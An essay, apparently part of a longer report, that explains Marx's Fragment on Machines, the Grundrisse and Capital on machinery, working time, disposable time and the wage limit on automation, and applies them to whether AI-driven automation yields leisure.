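# Marx's Fragment on Machines and whether AI automation leads to leisure

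## The question and the terms it needs

The Fragment on Machines is a passage of about twenty pages in the *Grundrisse*, the economic notebooks that Karl Marx filled in 1857 and 1858 and never published. The passage, which was given its title later, starts on page 690 of Martin Nicolaus's English translation (1973). In it, Marx argued that machinery reduces human labour to a minimum and so creates the conditions for free time. He was writing about steam-driven factories. Readers now apply the same claim to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that can write, program, translate and analyse, and ask whether the labour these systems save will turn into leisure. Marx himself gave reasons for doubt, some in the same notebooks and more in *Capital*, whose first volume came out in 1867.

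Bertrand Russell illustrated the difficulty in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) with pin-makers who, working eight hours a day, produce all the pins the world wants. An invention then lets each of them make twice as many, so they could all go home after four hours. Russell thought that they would instead keep working eight, some employers would go bankrupt because of unsold pins, and half the pin-makers would lose their jobs. The total hours off work would be the same as if everyone had worked four hours, but the unemployed would have most of them.

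Russell assumed that pins were already so cheap that a lower price would attract hardly any new buyers. Without that assumption, the price could fall and sales could double, and everyone would keep their job and the eight-hour day. So a machine that halves the labour needed to make a product could halve the working day, halve the workforce, double the output, or produce some mixture of these, and its technical design does not determine which.

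### Value, wages and the working day

Marx's terms are useful here because they express wages, profits and free time in the same unit, the hour. He defined a commodity's value as the labour time that a society normally needs to produce it, which is different from its usefulness. *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, the opening section of *Capital*, uses the example of the power-loom, which Marx reckoned had roughly halved the labour of weaving yarn into cloth in England. Hand-loom weavers still needed as long as before, but an hour of their weaving now counted as only half an hour, because that was all the work normally took. Their cloth was therefore worth less, though it was as warm as ever. On this definition, if productivity doubles, an hour of work produces twice as many useful things but the same amount of value.

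A worker sells an employer labour-power, the capacity to work for an agreed time. Its value is the labour time needed to produce the goods that workers and their families ordinarily live on, plus the cost of training. These goods include more than the bare means of survival, because what counts as a normal life depends on the country and the period. Marx called this the "historical and moral element" in wages.

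The worker spends part of the working day producing the equivalent of their own wage. Marx called this part necessary labour. The rest of the day is surplus labour, and its product goes to the employer. Surplus value is surplus labour expressed as value, and is the source of profit, interest and rent.

In a footnote to *Capital Volume One*, Marx admitted that he used "necessary labour-time" both for the time that any commodity takes to make and for the part of the working day that covers wages. From here on, "necessary labour" has only the wage meaning, whether or not society needs the work. A nurse in a private hospital performs surplus labour in the last hours of a shift, and someone who makes novelty key-rings performs necessary labour in the first hours.

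Marx worked out the split for a cotton mill with 10,000 spindles, mostly from figures that a Manchester spinner gave him. In a week the mill produced yarn worth £510. Cotton, coal, rent, and wear on the machinery accounted for £378 and wages for £52, which left a surplus of £80. Money spent on materials and equipment is constant capital (c). Marx called it constant because he held that cotton and spindles pass their own value on to the yarn and add no more. Wages are variable capital (v), because workers add more value than their wages cost. The mill's workers added £132 in the week, £52 for themselves and £80 for the employer. In a ten-hour day, that is just under four hours of necessary labour and just over six of surplus labour. Surplus value divided by wages, s/v, is the rate of surplus value, here about 154 per cent. The rate of profit divides the surplus by all the capital advanced,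 s/(c+v), so it is lower.

Fixed capital is the part of constant capital that lasts through many rounds of production, such as machinery and buildings. Marx put the price of the mill's spindles at £10,000 and supposed that they lost a tenth of their value each year, so about £20 of that value passed into each week's yarn. The raw cotton was also constant capital, but it was not fixed because the mill used it up in a single round. *Capital Volume II* (1885) groups such materials with wages as circulating capital. If a firm runs AI on its own servers, the servers are fixed capital, while the electricity they use is constant capital but not fixed.

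Many economists reject the premise that labour alone creates new value. The division of the working day still works as accounting without that premise, because it is the proportion in which wages and other incomes divide the value a business adds to its materials. In the mill, wages took 39 per cent of that value. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is a closely related modern measure.

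### A ten-hour day

In a ten-hour working day, five hours might be necessary labour and five surplus. If productivity doubles in the industries that supply what workers buy, and workers keep buying the same goods, necessary labour falls to 2.5 hours because those goods take half as long to make. The 2.5 hours freed could be used in several ways.

| Result | Working day | Hours that cover wages | Surplus hours | Goods the worker can buy |
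|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 5 | 5 | as before |
| Same day | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | as before |
| Same surplus | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | as before |
| Same ratio, shorter day | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | as before |
| Same ratio, same day | 10 | 5 | 5 | twice as many |

The calculation comes from Marx's *Grundrisse*, where he did it in fractions of a day. He pointed out that three-quarters of a day would now bring the employer the same surplus value that a whole day brought before, but he expected the employer to insist on the whole day. In the 7.5-hour case, the worker gets all the released time and the employer keeps the same surplus value as before.

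The five-hour day halves the employer's surplus, measured in hours of labour, but the effect on what the employer can consume depends on where productivity has risen. If it has doubled in every industry, 2.5 hours of labour yield as many goods as five hours used to. Employer and worker could then both consume as much as before, and the worker would have five more free hours a day. This is Russell's four-hour pin factory extended to a whole economy. If only the goods that workers buy have become cheaper, an employer who spends the surplus on other things can afford half as many of them as before.

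In the table's last row, workers take the gain as goods instead of time. Marx discussed this case in *Capital*, where money wages stay the same, prices halve, and workers and employers each get twice as many goods as before. He also allowed for intermediate outcomes, depending on how hard employers press and how well workers resist. If the day stays at ten hours and wages settle at the equivalent of four, the worker can buy 60 per cent more than before the change, and surplus labour still rises from five hours to six. Living standards can therefore rise for a long time while the working day stays the same length and the employer's share grows. Once people regard the higher standard as normal, it becomes part of what wages have to cover, so necessary labour goes back up. Marx thought necessary labour would rise in this way even in a society without capitalists, because people would expect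 to live better and would also have to set aside some labour for reserves and investment.

A single invention rarely does what the example supposes. Marx noted that cheaper goods reduce necessary labour only to the extent that workers buy them or buy things made with them. If shirts account for a tenth of a worker's spending, or half an hour of the five hours of necessary labour, then doubling productivity in shirt-making takes a quarter of an hour off the necessary part of the day. Doubling productivity takes nothing off if workers don't buy the good or anything made with it. The pin factory is therefore a smaller problem than the ten-hour day, which concerns the labour behind a whole standard of living rather than the labour in a single trade.

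Each doubling of productivity also frees less time than the one before, because it halves a smaller amount of necessary labour. The first doubling frees 2.5 hours, the second 1.25 hours, and the third about 37 minutes. After the first doubling, 7.5 hours of an unchanged ten-hour day are surplus labour. Further gains in productivity can cut necessary labour by at most another 2.5 hours, so a much shorter day would have to come mainly from reducing surplus labour. Marx's term "disposable time" covers all the time beyond what people need to produce necessities, whether they spend it at leisure or working for an employer.

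### Adoption, re-employment and leisure

The ten-hour example holds only if the improved method is in use and the worker still has a job. Neither condition is guaranteed, and the claim that automation leads to leisure involves three questions.

One question is about adoption, or whether employers in fact replace labour with the machine. An invention that could do a job may go unused because it costs more than the people it would replace, makes mistakes that someone has to catch, or handles only the easy part of the work.

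A hundred people working ten-hour days supply 1,000 hours of labour a day. If their employer now needs only 500 hours and keeps the ten-hour day, fifty of them lose their jobs. They may be re-employed in a growing trade or in worse-paid work, or they may find no work.

The question of leisure is whether people get the saved time as time off they can afford. Shorter working days, longer holidays and earlier retirement all count. Unemployment without an income does not, even though the total number of idle hours in Russell's example is the same.

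An answer to one of these tells us little about the others. If employers automate quickly and every displaced worker finds a new job within a month at the old hours, output grows but nobody gains leisure. Leisure can also grow without new machinery. Before productivity rises, a law or a strike could cut the original ten-hour day to nine hours by taking an hour out of the surplus. Marx analysed that case separately, and observed that the usual arguments against a shorter day assume that productivity and the intensity of work stay fixed, whereas in reality they tend to change around the same time as hours do.

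A limit on automation is therefore different from a block on leisure. If a machine costs more than the wages it would save, employers don't install it and it saves no labour, which is a limit on automation. If an employer installs the machine but keeps everyone working ten hours a day, the machine saves labour but something blocks the workers from gaining leisure. The two require different evidence. Slow adoption of AI would not show what happens to working time at firms that do adopt it, and an unchanged working week would not prove that AI saves no labour. They also have different remedies, since a lower price for the machine removes the cost limit but does not shorten the working day.

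In this report, a counter-tendency is any mechanism that limits automation or stops the labour it saves from becoming leisure. Marx used a similar-sounding but narrower term, "counteracting influences", for forces that slow or reverse a fall in the rate of profit. *Capital Vol. III Part III* (1894) lists six of them: more intense exploitation of workers, wages below the value of labour-power, cheaper machinery and materials, a surplus of unemployed workers, foreign trade, and the growth of share capital.

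Some of these are also counter-tendencies in the broader sense. Longer working days support profits and use up free time. A large pool of unemployed people willing to work for little supports profits and, as Marx noted, lets some trades carry on by hand when machines could do the work. Cheaper machinery is a counteracting influence because it supports the rate of profit by lowering the cost of constant capital, but it also gives employers a reason to automate more. A household's preference for a bigger income over a shorter week is a counter-tendency in the broader sense but is not on Marx's list.

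### What counts as cognitive work

The machines in Marx's examples spin and weave. AI mostly affects cognitive work, meaning tasks whose main result is information, a judgement or a decision, such as drafting a contract, writing software, reading a scan, answering a customer's complaint or planning a delivery route. Lifting a patient and laying bricks count as physical tasks, although both take thought.

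Marx's definitions cover both mental and manual labour. He described labour-power as the "mental and physical capabilities" that a person uses in producing anything useful, and he described even tailoring and weaving as an expenditure of "brains, nerves, and muscles". An accountant's day divides into necessary and surplus labour in the same way as a spinner's.

Cognitive work differs from skilled work. Copying figures between forms is cognitive but takes little training, while joinery is largely physical and takes years to learn. A single occupation can also combine different kinds of work. A nurse writes up notes and changes dressings, and a lawyer appears in court and drafts documents, which software can partly do. It is therefore safer to ask which tasks a machine takes over than which jobs. Checking an AI system's draft is also cognitive work, so a firm can automate the drafting and still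 need the person who used to do it, for fewer or different hours.

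## What the Fragment on Machines says, 1857–1858

Marx wrote the Fragment during a financial crisis that broke out in August 1857 and spread from country to country. He had been waiting for such a moment since the uprisings of 1848. He expected new revolutions across Europe and wanted his economic theory ready in time. He was living in London, short of money, and usually worked until four in the morning. By May 1858 he had filled seven notebooks with a rough draft and three more with material on the crisis. His friend Friedrich Engels was dealing with bad debts and falling prices in Manchester. In his *Letter to Karl Marx, December 11, 1857* (first published in 1913), Engels told Marx that overproduction had never been so general.

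The Fragment begins near the end of the sixth notebook, from February 1858, and continues into the seventh. Marx was writing for himself, so he argues with other economists, copies out their sentences and leaves reminders to come back to a point. He also writes about "capital" as if it had aims of its own. He means that money counts as capital only while its owner uses it to make more money, so an owner who settled for a fixed profit would no longer be a capitalist. Competition between firms would give owners a more ordinary reason to keep seeking more profit, but he put off discussing it.

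### The six-hour day of 1821

Marx took the idea that free time is wealth from an anonymous pamphlet of about forty pages, published in February 1821 as a letter to the politician Lord John Russell. The likely author is Charles Wentworth Dilke, a literary editor. His grandson found a copy among Dilke's papers with a note acknowledging authorship.

In *The Source and Remedy of the National Difficulties*, Dilke imagined a country that produces in one year enough to live on for two. Either the extra year's goods go to waste or everybody stops working for a year. The people who own the surplus will accept neither, so they pay others to build machines, and when the machines start up the country produces even more and faces the same choice on a larger scale. Capital accumulates with each round, and the interest its owners can charge falls until nobody will give up any labour to use it. After that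 there is no point in producing as much as possible, and people who used to work twelve hours would work six. Dilke called this national prosperity. He wrote that wealth is the liberty to rest, enjoy life and improve the mind, and that "it is disposable time, and nothing more."

Dilke thought the day was close. Each productive worker turned out two, ten or twenty times what they consumed, so it could "never be far off". Yet he saw that it had not arrived, and that British labourers, with all their canals and machinery, worked longer hours than the first Celt to settle the island. He blamed waste. Capitalists stopped working and lived on interest, other people made their luxuries, and the government spent taxes on wars. If each worker in a society of a hundred can support two people, then fifty people who do not work use up the whole surplus. He did not think labourers had a real grievance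 against capital itself. He argued that if governments stopped destroying the surplus, capital would become so plentiful that its owners would have to go back to work.

Tom Walker, who has written a series of essays on the pamphlet's influence, reports in *Ambivalence* that Marx wrote a thousand-word summary of it in an 1851 notebook. In *From the archives*, Walker argues that Marx paid most attention to the first six pages and passed quickly over the rest, where Dilke blames government and recommends free trade. In later notes, Marx objected that the pamphlet had overlooked two things, but he named only one of them, unemployment.

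Marx also changed the wording. On page 706 of the *Grundrisse*, he puts in quotation marks the claim that wealth "is not command over surplus labour time" but disposable time "for every individual and the whole society". Neither phrase is in Dilke's paragraph on the six-hour day. Dilke contrasted a rich nation with one that works too much, while in Marx's version the contrast is with people who are rich because others work for them.

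### From machinery to free time

Marx began *The Fragment on Machines* by describing how the worker's tools develop into an automatic system of machinery. On page 693 he wrote that capital necessarily tends to raise productivity and to cut necessary labour as far as possible, and that machinery puts this tendency into effect. Necessary labour is the paid part of the working day, so cutting it need not shorten the day as a whole.

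On page 704, Marx describes how machines take over work. Employers divide a craft into separate operations, which become simpler and more mechanical until a machine can do them. Marx thought that most machinery had developed this way. Invention becomes a business in its own right only once industry is large, with people designing machines directly from mechanical and chemical laws. Either way, a skill that used to belong to the worker becomes a property of the machine, and the worker's labour-power loses value.

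On page 705 Marx described a worker whose remaining role is supervision, a human being who "steps to the side of the production process" and relates to it as "watchman and regulator". This doesn't necessarily mean less work, since a watchman can still have a twelve-hour shift. Marx had already described factory workers on pages 692 and 693 as people who watch over a machine and guard against interruptions, but there the machine determines everything they do. On page 705 people have control. They collectively understand nature and direct it, and this shared ability becomes the main source of wealth.

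Marx argued on pages 704 and 705 that output in large industry depends less on the hours people work than on science and technology. Suppose a hundred weavers, working ten hours a day, make 1,000 metres of cloth, and better machines raise this to 100,000 metres. By Marx's definition, the weavers still add the same value, 1,000 hours of labour, to a hundred times as much cloth. He added that the power of the machines is out of all proportion to the labour spent building them. That power comes from a society's accumulated knowledge, which he called the "general intellect" on page 706, a phrase that later readers have interpreted in very different ways.

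Employers still count in hours because their profit comes from surplus labour. Marx therefore calls capital "the moving contradiction" (p. 706). It pushes labour time towards a minimum while keeping labour time as the only measure and source of wealth.

Marx had tried to put numbers on this earlier in the *Grundrisse*. In his most extreme case, a worker needs only a thousandth of the day to cover the wage, or about 43 seconds of a twelve-hour day. Even if productivity rises a thousandfold, the employer cannot gain more than those 43 seconds. Marx concluded that higher productivity would no longer matter to capital, which "would have ceased to be capital", though he noted that the calculation left out factors that would change it considerably. The arithmetic supports a slowdown better than a collapse, because the employer still profits from the rest of the day and loses only a reason to raise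 productivity further.

The Fragment nevertheless forecasts a collapse once direct labour is no longer the great source of wealth. Labour time must then stop being the measure of wealth, Marx wrote on page 705, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". He meant production for sale, in which labour time regulates what goods exchange for. He did not explain how the breakdown would happen, for example through unsaleable goods, vanishing profits or a revolt.

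Uchida (1988), in *Marx's Grundrisse and Hegel's Logic*, supplies the missing mechanism for the breakdown. Firms compete for extra profit by reducing the labour in each product, and eventually so little is left that labour can no longer be the basis of value. But less labour in each product need not mean less labour overall, because firms can make more products. Marx makes this point on page 701, where he writes that employers minimise the labour in each object in order to employ "a maximum of labour in the maximum number of such objects".

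Marx uses "minimum" in three senses. It means the paid part of the working day on page 693, the labour in a single object on page 701, and the labour of society as a whole on pages 706 and 708. Machines can reduce the labour in every object without shortening anyone's working day, as in Russell's pin factory. People gain free time only if the total work they have to do falls.

Marx thought this required workers to take control of the surplus. He wrote on page 708 that, as the contradiction develops, it becomes evident that workers as a whole "must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour". After that, he wrote, people's needs will determine how much necessary work there is, productivity will grow rapidly, and "disposable time will grow for all". The machines would not have to change. He had argued on pages 699 and 700 that machinery remains useful when it is no longer capital, and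 that capitalist ownership need not be the best way to use it.

Of these claims, Marx presented the falling amount of labour in each product, the supervising worker and the growing role of science as already visible in large industry. His forecast that production for exchange will break down is conditional, since it begins with "as soon as". Free time for everyone depends on something workers would have to do, however much machinery there is. A reader can take the "must" on page 708 either as a prediction that they will act or as a statement of what leisure requires.

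A law that limits working hours turns some surplus labour into free time while the employer keeps the factory. This is the obvious objection to the idea that workers need to take over the whole surplus before they can have any of it as leisure, but Marx does not address it in the Fragment. Parliament had passed a ten-hour limit for women and young people in textile mills in 1847, and he had mentioned the ten hours' bill in an earlier notebook.

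Marx's idea of leisure was also more demanding than that of Dilke, who was happy for people to spend their six free hours asleep in the shade. Marx described free time as "both idle time and time for higher activity", and thought it would change people. They would return to work knowing more and able to do more, so free time would raise productivity (pages 711 and 712). He expected work to continue, and rejected the hope of the French socialist Charles Fourier that labour could become play. In another passage of *The Grundrisse*, arguing against Adam Smith's view of work as a sacrifice of rest, he gave composing music as an example of work that is free but extremely hard.

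### The obstacles in the same pages

In the Fragment's most hopeful sentence, on page 701, Marx wrote that capital "quite unintentionally" reduces human labour to a minimum, and that this will benefit "emancipated labour" and is the condition of its emancipation. A few lines earlier, he called it absurd to claim that employers use machinery to shorten the worker's labour. He wrote that they use it only to the extent that it lets the worker spend a larger part of the day working for them. In the ten-hour example from the previous section, the employer installs the machine because it raises surplus labour from 5 hours to 7.5.

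The word "only" makes this a limit on automation as well as a barrier to leisure. A capitalist would not install a machine that made the work easier without increasing the surplus. In the 1860s, Marx developed this idea into a comparison between a machine's cost and the wages it saves.

On page 702, Marx gives another limit, based on the English writer Piercy Ravenstone. A machine takes so much labour to build that it is rarely worth building for a single worker, but it is worth building if it assists thousands. Ravenstone concluded that machinery is most common in populous countries with many idle people, and that a shortage of workers does not bring it into use. Marx repeated this claim, but it seems too strong. An employer who cannot find workers has a reason to want a machine, and Marx himself noted that cheap labour keeps some trades working by hand.

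Expensive machines also give employers a reason to keep the factory running. Raw cotton can be stored for later use, but Marx argued on page 703 that an idle machine loses its usefulness without passing any value on to a product. The more a firm has invested in machinery, the more each interruption costs it. Marx did not mention working hours here, but his argument implies that a mill owner with £10,000 of spindles would lose more by closing early than a master with a few hand tools.

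Some of the saved time goes into making more machines. Marx wrote on page 707 that if food and clothing take less labour, a society can put more labour into railways, canals and telegraphs, which nobody can eat or wear and may take years to prove useful. On page 709 he copied out Dilke's example of the country with a two-year harvest, whose owners set people to building machinery. Dilke saw this as a stage on the way to the six-hour day, but Marx saw it as a normal use of surplus labour under capitalism and gave no reason for it to stop at a particular level of wealth.

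On page 708, Marx writes that capital is "despite itself" a means of creating free time for the whole society, but that it always tends "to create disposable time" and also "to convert it into surplus labour". Under capitalism, as in earlier societies, this free time belongs to a few.

Marx then described what happens if the first part goes too well. Firms produce more than they can sell at a profit, "and then necessary labour is interrupted". Employers stop production because they cannot turn the surplus into money, and workers lose the hours in which they earn their wages, so their time off comes without income. Engels had reported such a glut from Manchester a couple of months before. Dilke would have taken an excess of goods as the signal to shorten the working day, but in Marx's account it leads employers to close the factory.

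### Workers whom employers do not need

Before writing the Fragment, Marx worked through a small version of this problem in the fourth notebook. A manufacturer with 100 thalers of capital spends 60 on materials and tools and 40 on four workers. Productivity then doubles while the quantity of cotton to be spun stays the same, so the spinning takes two full days of work instead of four.

The employer could keep all four workers on half-days at full pay. Marx considered this and dismissed it, because the employer would be paying two workers too many and making the workers "a present of the productive force", which he said does not happen in practice. Two workers lose their jobs instead. Russell described the same outcome in his pin factory example 74 years later.

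Marx then asked how much work the saved wages could create. The employer can invest the 20 leftover thalers in the business, but under the new method three-quarters of any investment goes on materials and tools.

| Situation | Total capital (thalers) | Materials and tools | Wages | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Same output, new method | 80 | 60 | 20 | 2 |
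| Saved wages reinvested | 100 | 75 | 25 | 2.5 |
| All four employed again | 160 | 120 | 40 | 4 |

The saved wages restore half a job. The capital has to grow by 60 per cent before it can employ all four workers again. At 3 per cent a year, that takes about sixteen years, during which productivity may rise again. The money saved on wages is therefore not enough by itself to re-employ the people who used to earn it. This does not prove that unemployment is permanent, since capital can grow faster than this, and the displaced workers might find jobs in a trade that uses less machinery.

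On pages 397 to 401 Marx extended this to a whole population. He suggested that six million people working twelve hours a day amount to a single working day of 72 million hours, and that the same rules apply to it. For six workers the day is 72 hours. If necessary labour falls by 24 hours, "two days of necessary labour fall away", which he took to mean two fewer workers. He could have divided the 24 hours among all six and shortened each one's day by four hours, but he did not, because an employer makes nothing from those free hours.

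Employers want more workers in total, because each one adds surplus labour, but they also want to pay for as little labour as possible for a given surplus. Marx therefore expected capital to enlarge the working population and continually make part of it surplus, "useless until such time as capital can utilize it". In a note he added that surplus labour has a counterpart, "minus-labour". Capitalists, their servants and paupers live on what others produce, and some people gain time for science and art. So some people already had leisure in 1858 because others worked more than they needed to for themselves.

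In the sixth notebook, Marx explains why unemployed workers cannot support themselves by working fewer hours. A worker might need only five hours' labour to earn a living, but nobody will hire that worker for five hours without getting another five as well. Workers can perform their necessary labour, the labour they need to live on, only if their surplus labour has value for capital (p. 609). If it has none, their necessary labour becomes superfluous too. Marx had already called the free labourer a "virtual pauper" on page 604.

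This was also his answer to Thomas Malthus, who blamed poverty on population growing faster than food. Marx sided with David Ricardo, who had replied that the amount of grain in a country makes no difference to a worker without a job. Marx argued that a population is surplus in relation to the available employment, and that the same number of people might not be surplus under a different system. On page 610 he described how charity from the rest of society keeps the unemployed alive, which gives employers a reserve of workers they do not have to pay for. Walker's *Marx's Fetters and the Ambivalence of Disposable Time* (2026) describes this reserve as a stabilising mechanism, because it supplies cheap labour when business recovers from a crisis.

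Marx thought the reserve of unemployed workers could shrink as well as grow. Profits become new capital, and new capital needs workers, so the same process both creates unemployment and reduces it. He wrote that sometimes one effect is stronger and sometimes the other, but he did not say which would be stronger in the long run.

In his notebooks, Marx wrote the passages on surplus population before the famous pages on free time. This order shows that he was not an optimist in 1858 who discovered the obstacles only while writing *Capital*. Walker (2024) argues in *Pauperism and “minus-labour”* that the passages belong together because they all concern how necessary and superfluous labour change places.

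Marx's emphasis later changed. Walker's *Karl Marx, Revisionist* (2025) counts twelve uses of "disposable time" in the *Grundrisse*, fourteen in the manuscripts of 1861 to 1863, and only three in the German text of *Capital*, Volume I. Walker argues that Marx wrote that volume for a wider audience and emphasized the campaign for a legal limit on the working day.

### What Marx predicted, and by when

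Dilke believed that with good enough data one could calculate when the six-hour day would arrive "almost to an hour". Marx adopted the six hours, but the Fragment gives no date, and no level of productivity or share of automated work at which the breakdown is supposed to begin. Marx expresses the conditions as matters of degree, in phrases such as "to the degree that large industry develops" and "the more this contradiction develops". He did expect revolution soon in 1857, but because of the financial crisis, not because machines had reached some threshold.

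Uchida reads the passages on disposable time as a prediction that capitalism will eventually end. That is a fair reading of page 705, and on page 712 Marx called the negation of the bourgeois economy its "ultimate result". But the prediction has no date or measurable threshold, so it is hard to prove wrong. If capitalism still exists after another century of automation, a defender of the prediction can always reply that the contradiction has not developed far enough.

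The nearer-term claims are easier to check. Marx expected that as long as employers control the time machines save, they will use it for more surplus labour or employ fewer people. He ended the passage on disposable time with a stronger claim, adapted from Dilke's remark about the Celt, that the most developed machinery forces the worker to work longer than the savage does, or than the same worker did with the crudest tools. Historical records of working hours can contradict that claim.

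The rest of Marx's argument does not depend on his sentence about the savage. In the ten-hour example, necessary labour falls from 5 hours to 2.5. If the working day then falls to 9 hours, the worker gains an hour of leisure, but surplus labour still rises from 5 hours to 6.5. A shorter working day would therefore refute the sentence about the savage, but employers could still be taking most of the time that machines save.

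## When employers replace workers with machines, 1861–1867

In the Fragment, Marx wrote that employers use a machine only if it increases the surplus labour they receive, but he did not explain how an employer would work this out. He did not fully settle the question in the *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, where he argued that machine-made goods are cheaper when the machine contains less labour than it replaces. He measured the replaced labour by the value of the workers' labour-power, which leaves out their surplus labour. By 1867 he had separated the labour a machine replaces from the value of that labour-power. The machinery chapter of *Capital* has one test for whether a machine saves society labour and a stricter one for whether a firm will install it.

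### Two tests for a machine

A machine saves labour only if it takes less labour to make and run than it replaces. Otherwise, the work has only moved from one workshop to another. The labour needed for an hour's use is the labour that produced the coal and oil consumed and the share of the machine worn out in that hour. Marx calculated that mill workers spun 366 pounds of cotton in 150 hours, not counting the labour in the machinery, and that people with spinning wheels would have needed 27,000 hours.

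An employer, however, compares a machine's cost with the wages it saves, and wages pay for only part of the labour that workers perform. Marx illustrated this with figures from a lecture John Morton gave in 1861 on power in agriculture. Morton reckoned that a steam-engine costing threepence an hour did the work of 66 men, whose wages came to 15 shillings an hour. Marx assumed a rate of surplus value of 100 per cent, so the 66 men added 30 shillings of value in an hour.

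At threepence an hour, the engine easily passes both tests. Suppose instead that it cost 20 shillings an hour. If 66 hours of labour produce 30 shillings of value, 20 shillings represents 44 hours, so the engine would save 22 hours of labour for every hour it ran. But the farmer would keep the men, because replacing them would mean paying 20 shillings to avoid a wage bill of 15.

| Cost of the engine per hour | Labour it contains | Labour saved, out of 66 hours | Effect on the farmer's costs |
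|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pence | about half an hour | about 65 hours | saves 14s. 9d. |
| 12 shillings | about 26 hours | about 40 hours | saves 3s. |
| 20 shillings | 44 hours | 22 hours | adds 5s. |
| 32 shillings | about 70 hours | none | adds 17s. |

In Marx's symbols, a machine saves labour if it costs less than v + s, the whole value that the replaced workers add, but a firm installs it only if it costs less than v, their wages. This second condition is the wage limit. Firms therefore leave unused any labour-saving machine whose cost falls between the two amounts. The gap between them is the surplus, s, so it widens as the rate of surplus value rises. In the cotton mill described earlier, wages were 39 per cent of the value that workers added, so the mill would have installed a new machine only if it contained less than 39 per cent of the labour it replaced.

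*Capital Vol. III Part III* also has a version with fuller accounts, in which a new machine halves the labour needed for each item of an unnamed product but triples the wear on equipment. Engels, who edited that volume, noted that the passage reworks Marx's notes and goes beyond them in some points.

| Shillings per item | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on equipment | 0.5 | 1.5 |
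| Materials | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Wages | 2 | 1 |
| **Cost to the firm** | **20** | **20** |
| Surplus value | 2 | 1 |
| **Total value** | **22** | **21** |

The item now contains less labour, but the firm saves a shilling in wages and loses a shilling to wear on the machine. Even the first firm to install the machine would gain nothing, since its costs and selling price would stay the same. It would also have to scrap its existing equipment before it had worn out, and that loss would lead it to refuse the machine.

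### Does the wage limit need Marx's theory of value?

David Ricardo had already made the firm's comparison in money, without referring to surplus labour. In his example, a machine that lasts a year costs £5,000 and does the work of a hundred men, whose wages also come to £5,000, so the manufacturer has no reason to prefer either. If wages rise to £5,500, he buys the machine. Marx copied out the example in *Theories of Surplus Value*, his notes on earlier economists, and agreed with it.

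One objection is that workers also build the machine, so its price should rise with wages too. Ricardo replied that higher wages reduce profits in every trade, so the engineer who makes the machine would also have to accept a lower profit. Ricardo's argument depends on this lower profit. In his figures, the engineer pays 85 men £4,250 and makes a profit of £750. If wages rise by a tenth and the engineer keeps the same percentage profit, the price of the machine also rises to £5,500, and the manufacturer has no more reason to buy it than before. Higher wages encourage the use of machinery only when they raise the cost of the workers by more than the cost of the machine.

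An economist who rejects the labour theory of value can accept all of this, because it amounts to saying that firms choose the cheapest way to produce something. The same comparison applies to a subscription to AI software. The economist would, however, add interest on the money tied up in a machine, which Marx put off to his third volume. Machines can also save things other than wages. A Manchester manufacturer quoted in *Capital* replaced 75 carding engines, which comb out raw cotton, with 12 better ones. He needed 14 fewer workers, which saved £10 a week, and he also estimated a saving of about 10 per cent in cotton. A machine like that could cost more than the wages it saves and still pay for itself. So the wage limit holds strictly only when other costs stay the same, as the materials do in the Volume III example.

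The test for society relies more heavily on Marx's theory. Converting 20 shillings into 44 hours assumes that prices are proportional to labour, and for that to hold, the Volume III example has to assume an industry with an average mix of machinery and wages. One could avoid the problem by directly comparing the hours that engineers, miners and stokers put into the steam-engine with the hours that the 66 men no longer work.

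Even then, an economist might say that the farmer is right to refuse the 20-shilling engine. It uses up coal and iron as well as labour, and if nobody else would pay the men more than 15 shillings for the hour, replacing them wastes resources worth 5 shillings. The disagreement is about what an hour of a worker's time is worth, since the farmer values it at the wage, while Marx's test counts every hour in full, including the hours for which the worker gets nothing.

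In a footnote to *Capital*, Marx wrote that machinery would have a very different scope in a communist society. In the *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, he noted that if workers owned a machine that halved their work, each would work half a day, instead of half of them losing their jobs. Workers who owned their machines might well accept one that costs more than an employer would pay, because every hour it saved would be their own.

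### Where low wages kept machines out

Because the firm compares the machine's cost with wages, the same machine can be profitable in one country and not in another. If the 66 men earned 25 shillings an hour between them, the 20-shilling engine would be worth installing, although it would save the same number of hours as before. Marx used this reasoning to explain why English inventors made machines that only North Americans used.

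Marx also gave the opposite example of a stone-breaking machine that Americans had invented but the English did not use. He argued that employers paid English stone-breakers for so little of their labour that the machine would have raised costs. He added that women in England still occasionally hauled canal boats in place of horses. He wrote that the labour needed to produce a horse or a machine was known, but the cost of maintaining women from the surplus population was "below all calculation". He gave no prices for either example. Low wages may well have kept the English from using the stone-breaking machine, but they might also have heard about it late or doubted how well it worked.

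The cases involving new laws are better evidence, because the law changed the cost of labour and employers then adopted machines. The Factory Acts restricted young children to part of the day, so a woollen mill needed two sets of them to cover a full day. Parents refused to accept lower wages for half-time children than for full-time ones. Spinners of woollen yarn responded by installing the piecing machine, with which one person over 13 could do the work of four or six half-timers. According to the factory inspectors' reports for October 1858, the half-time system "stimulated" the invention, so more expensive labour affected what people invented as well as what firms bought.

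Marx wrote that mine-owners, too, turned to machinery only after Parliament had banned women, and children under ten, from working in mines. He did not give their wages, but a witness told a later inquiry that girls working above ground at collieries earned 1s. to 1s. 6d. a day for work that would otherwise have required a man paid 2s. 6d. If the difference was similar underground, the ban roughly doubled the cost of the labour it affected.

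Harry Cleaver's study guide to the chapter, also called *Machinery and Modern Industry*, treats this as a general pattern. In Cleaver's reading, once workers won legal limits on the working day, employers could no longer lengthen it and turned to machinery instead. If he is right, people who campaign for shorter hours or better pay can unintentionally speed up automation.

Mechanising one trade can also keep other trades from mechanising. The workers it displaces look for jobs elsewhere and accept lower pay, so machinery stops being worthwhile in those trades. An engine that costs 12 shillings an hour is cheaper than 66 men who together earn 15 shillings an hour. If competition for jobs pushes their combined wages down to 10 shillings, the men become cheaper, even though the engine would still save about 40 hours of labour.

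The hand-loom weavers are Marx's best-documented example of low pay keeping hand work in use. In 1827 the rector of Wilmslow in Cheshire, a Mr Turner, told a parliamentary committee that the power-loom would have replaced far more hand-looms if the weavers had not accepted lower wages. Those wages were no longer enough to live on, and the parish made up the difference out of local taxes. Employers could therefore ignore that part of the cost of hand-weaving when they compared hand-looms with power-looms.

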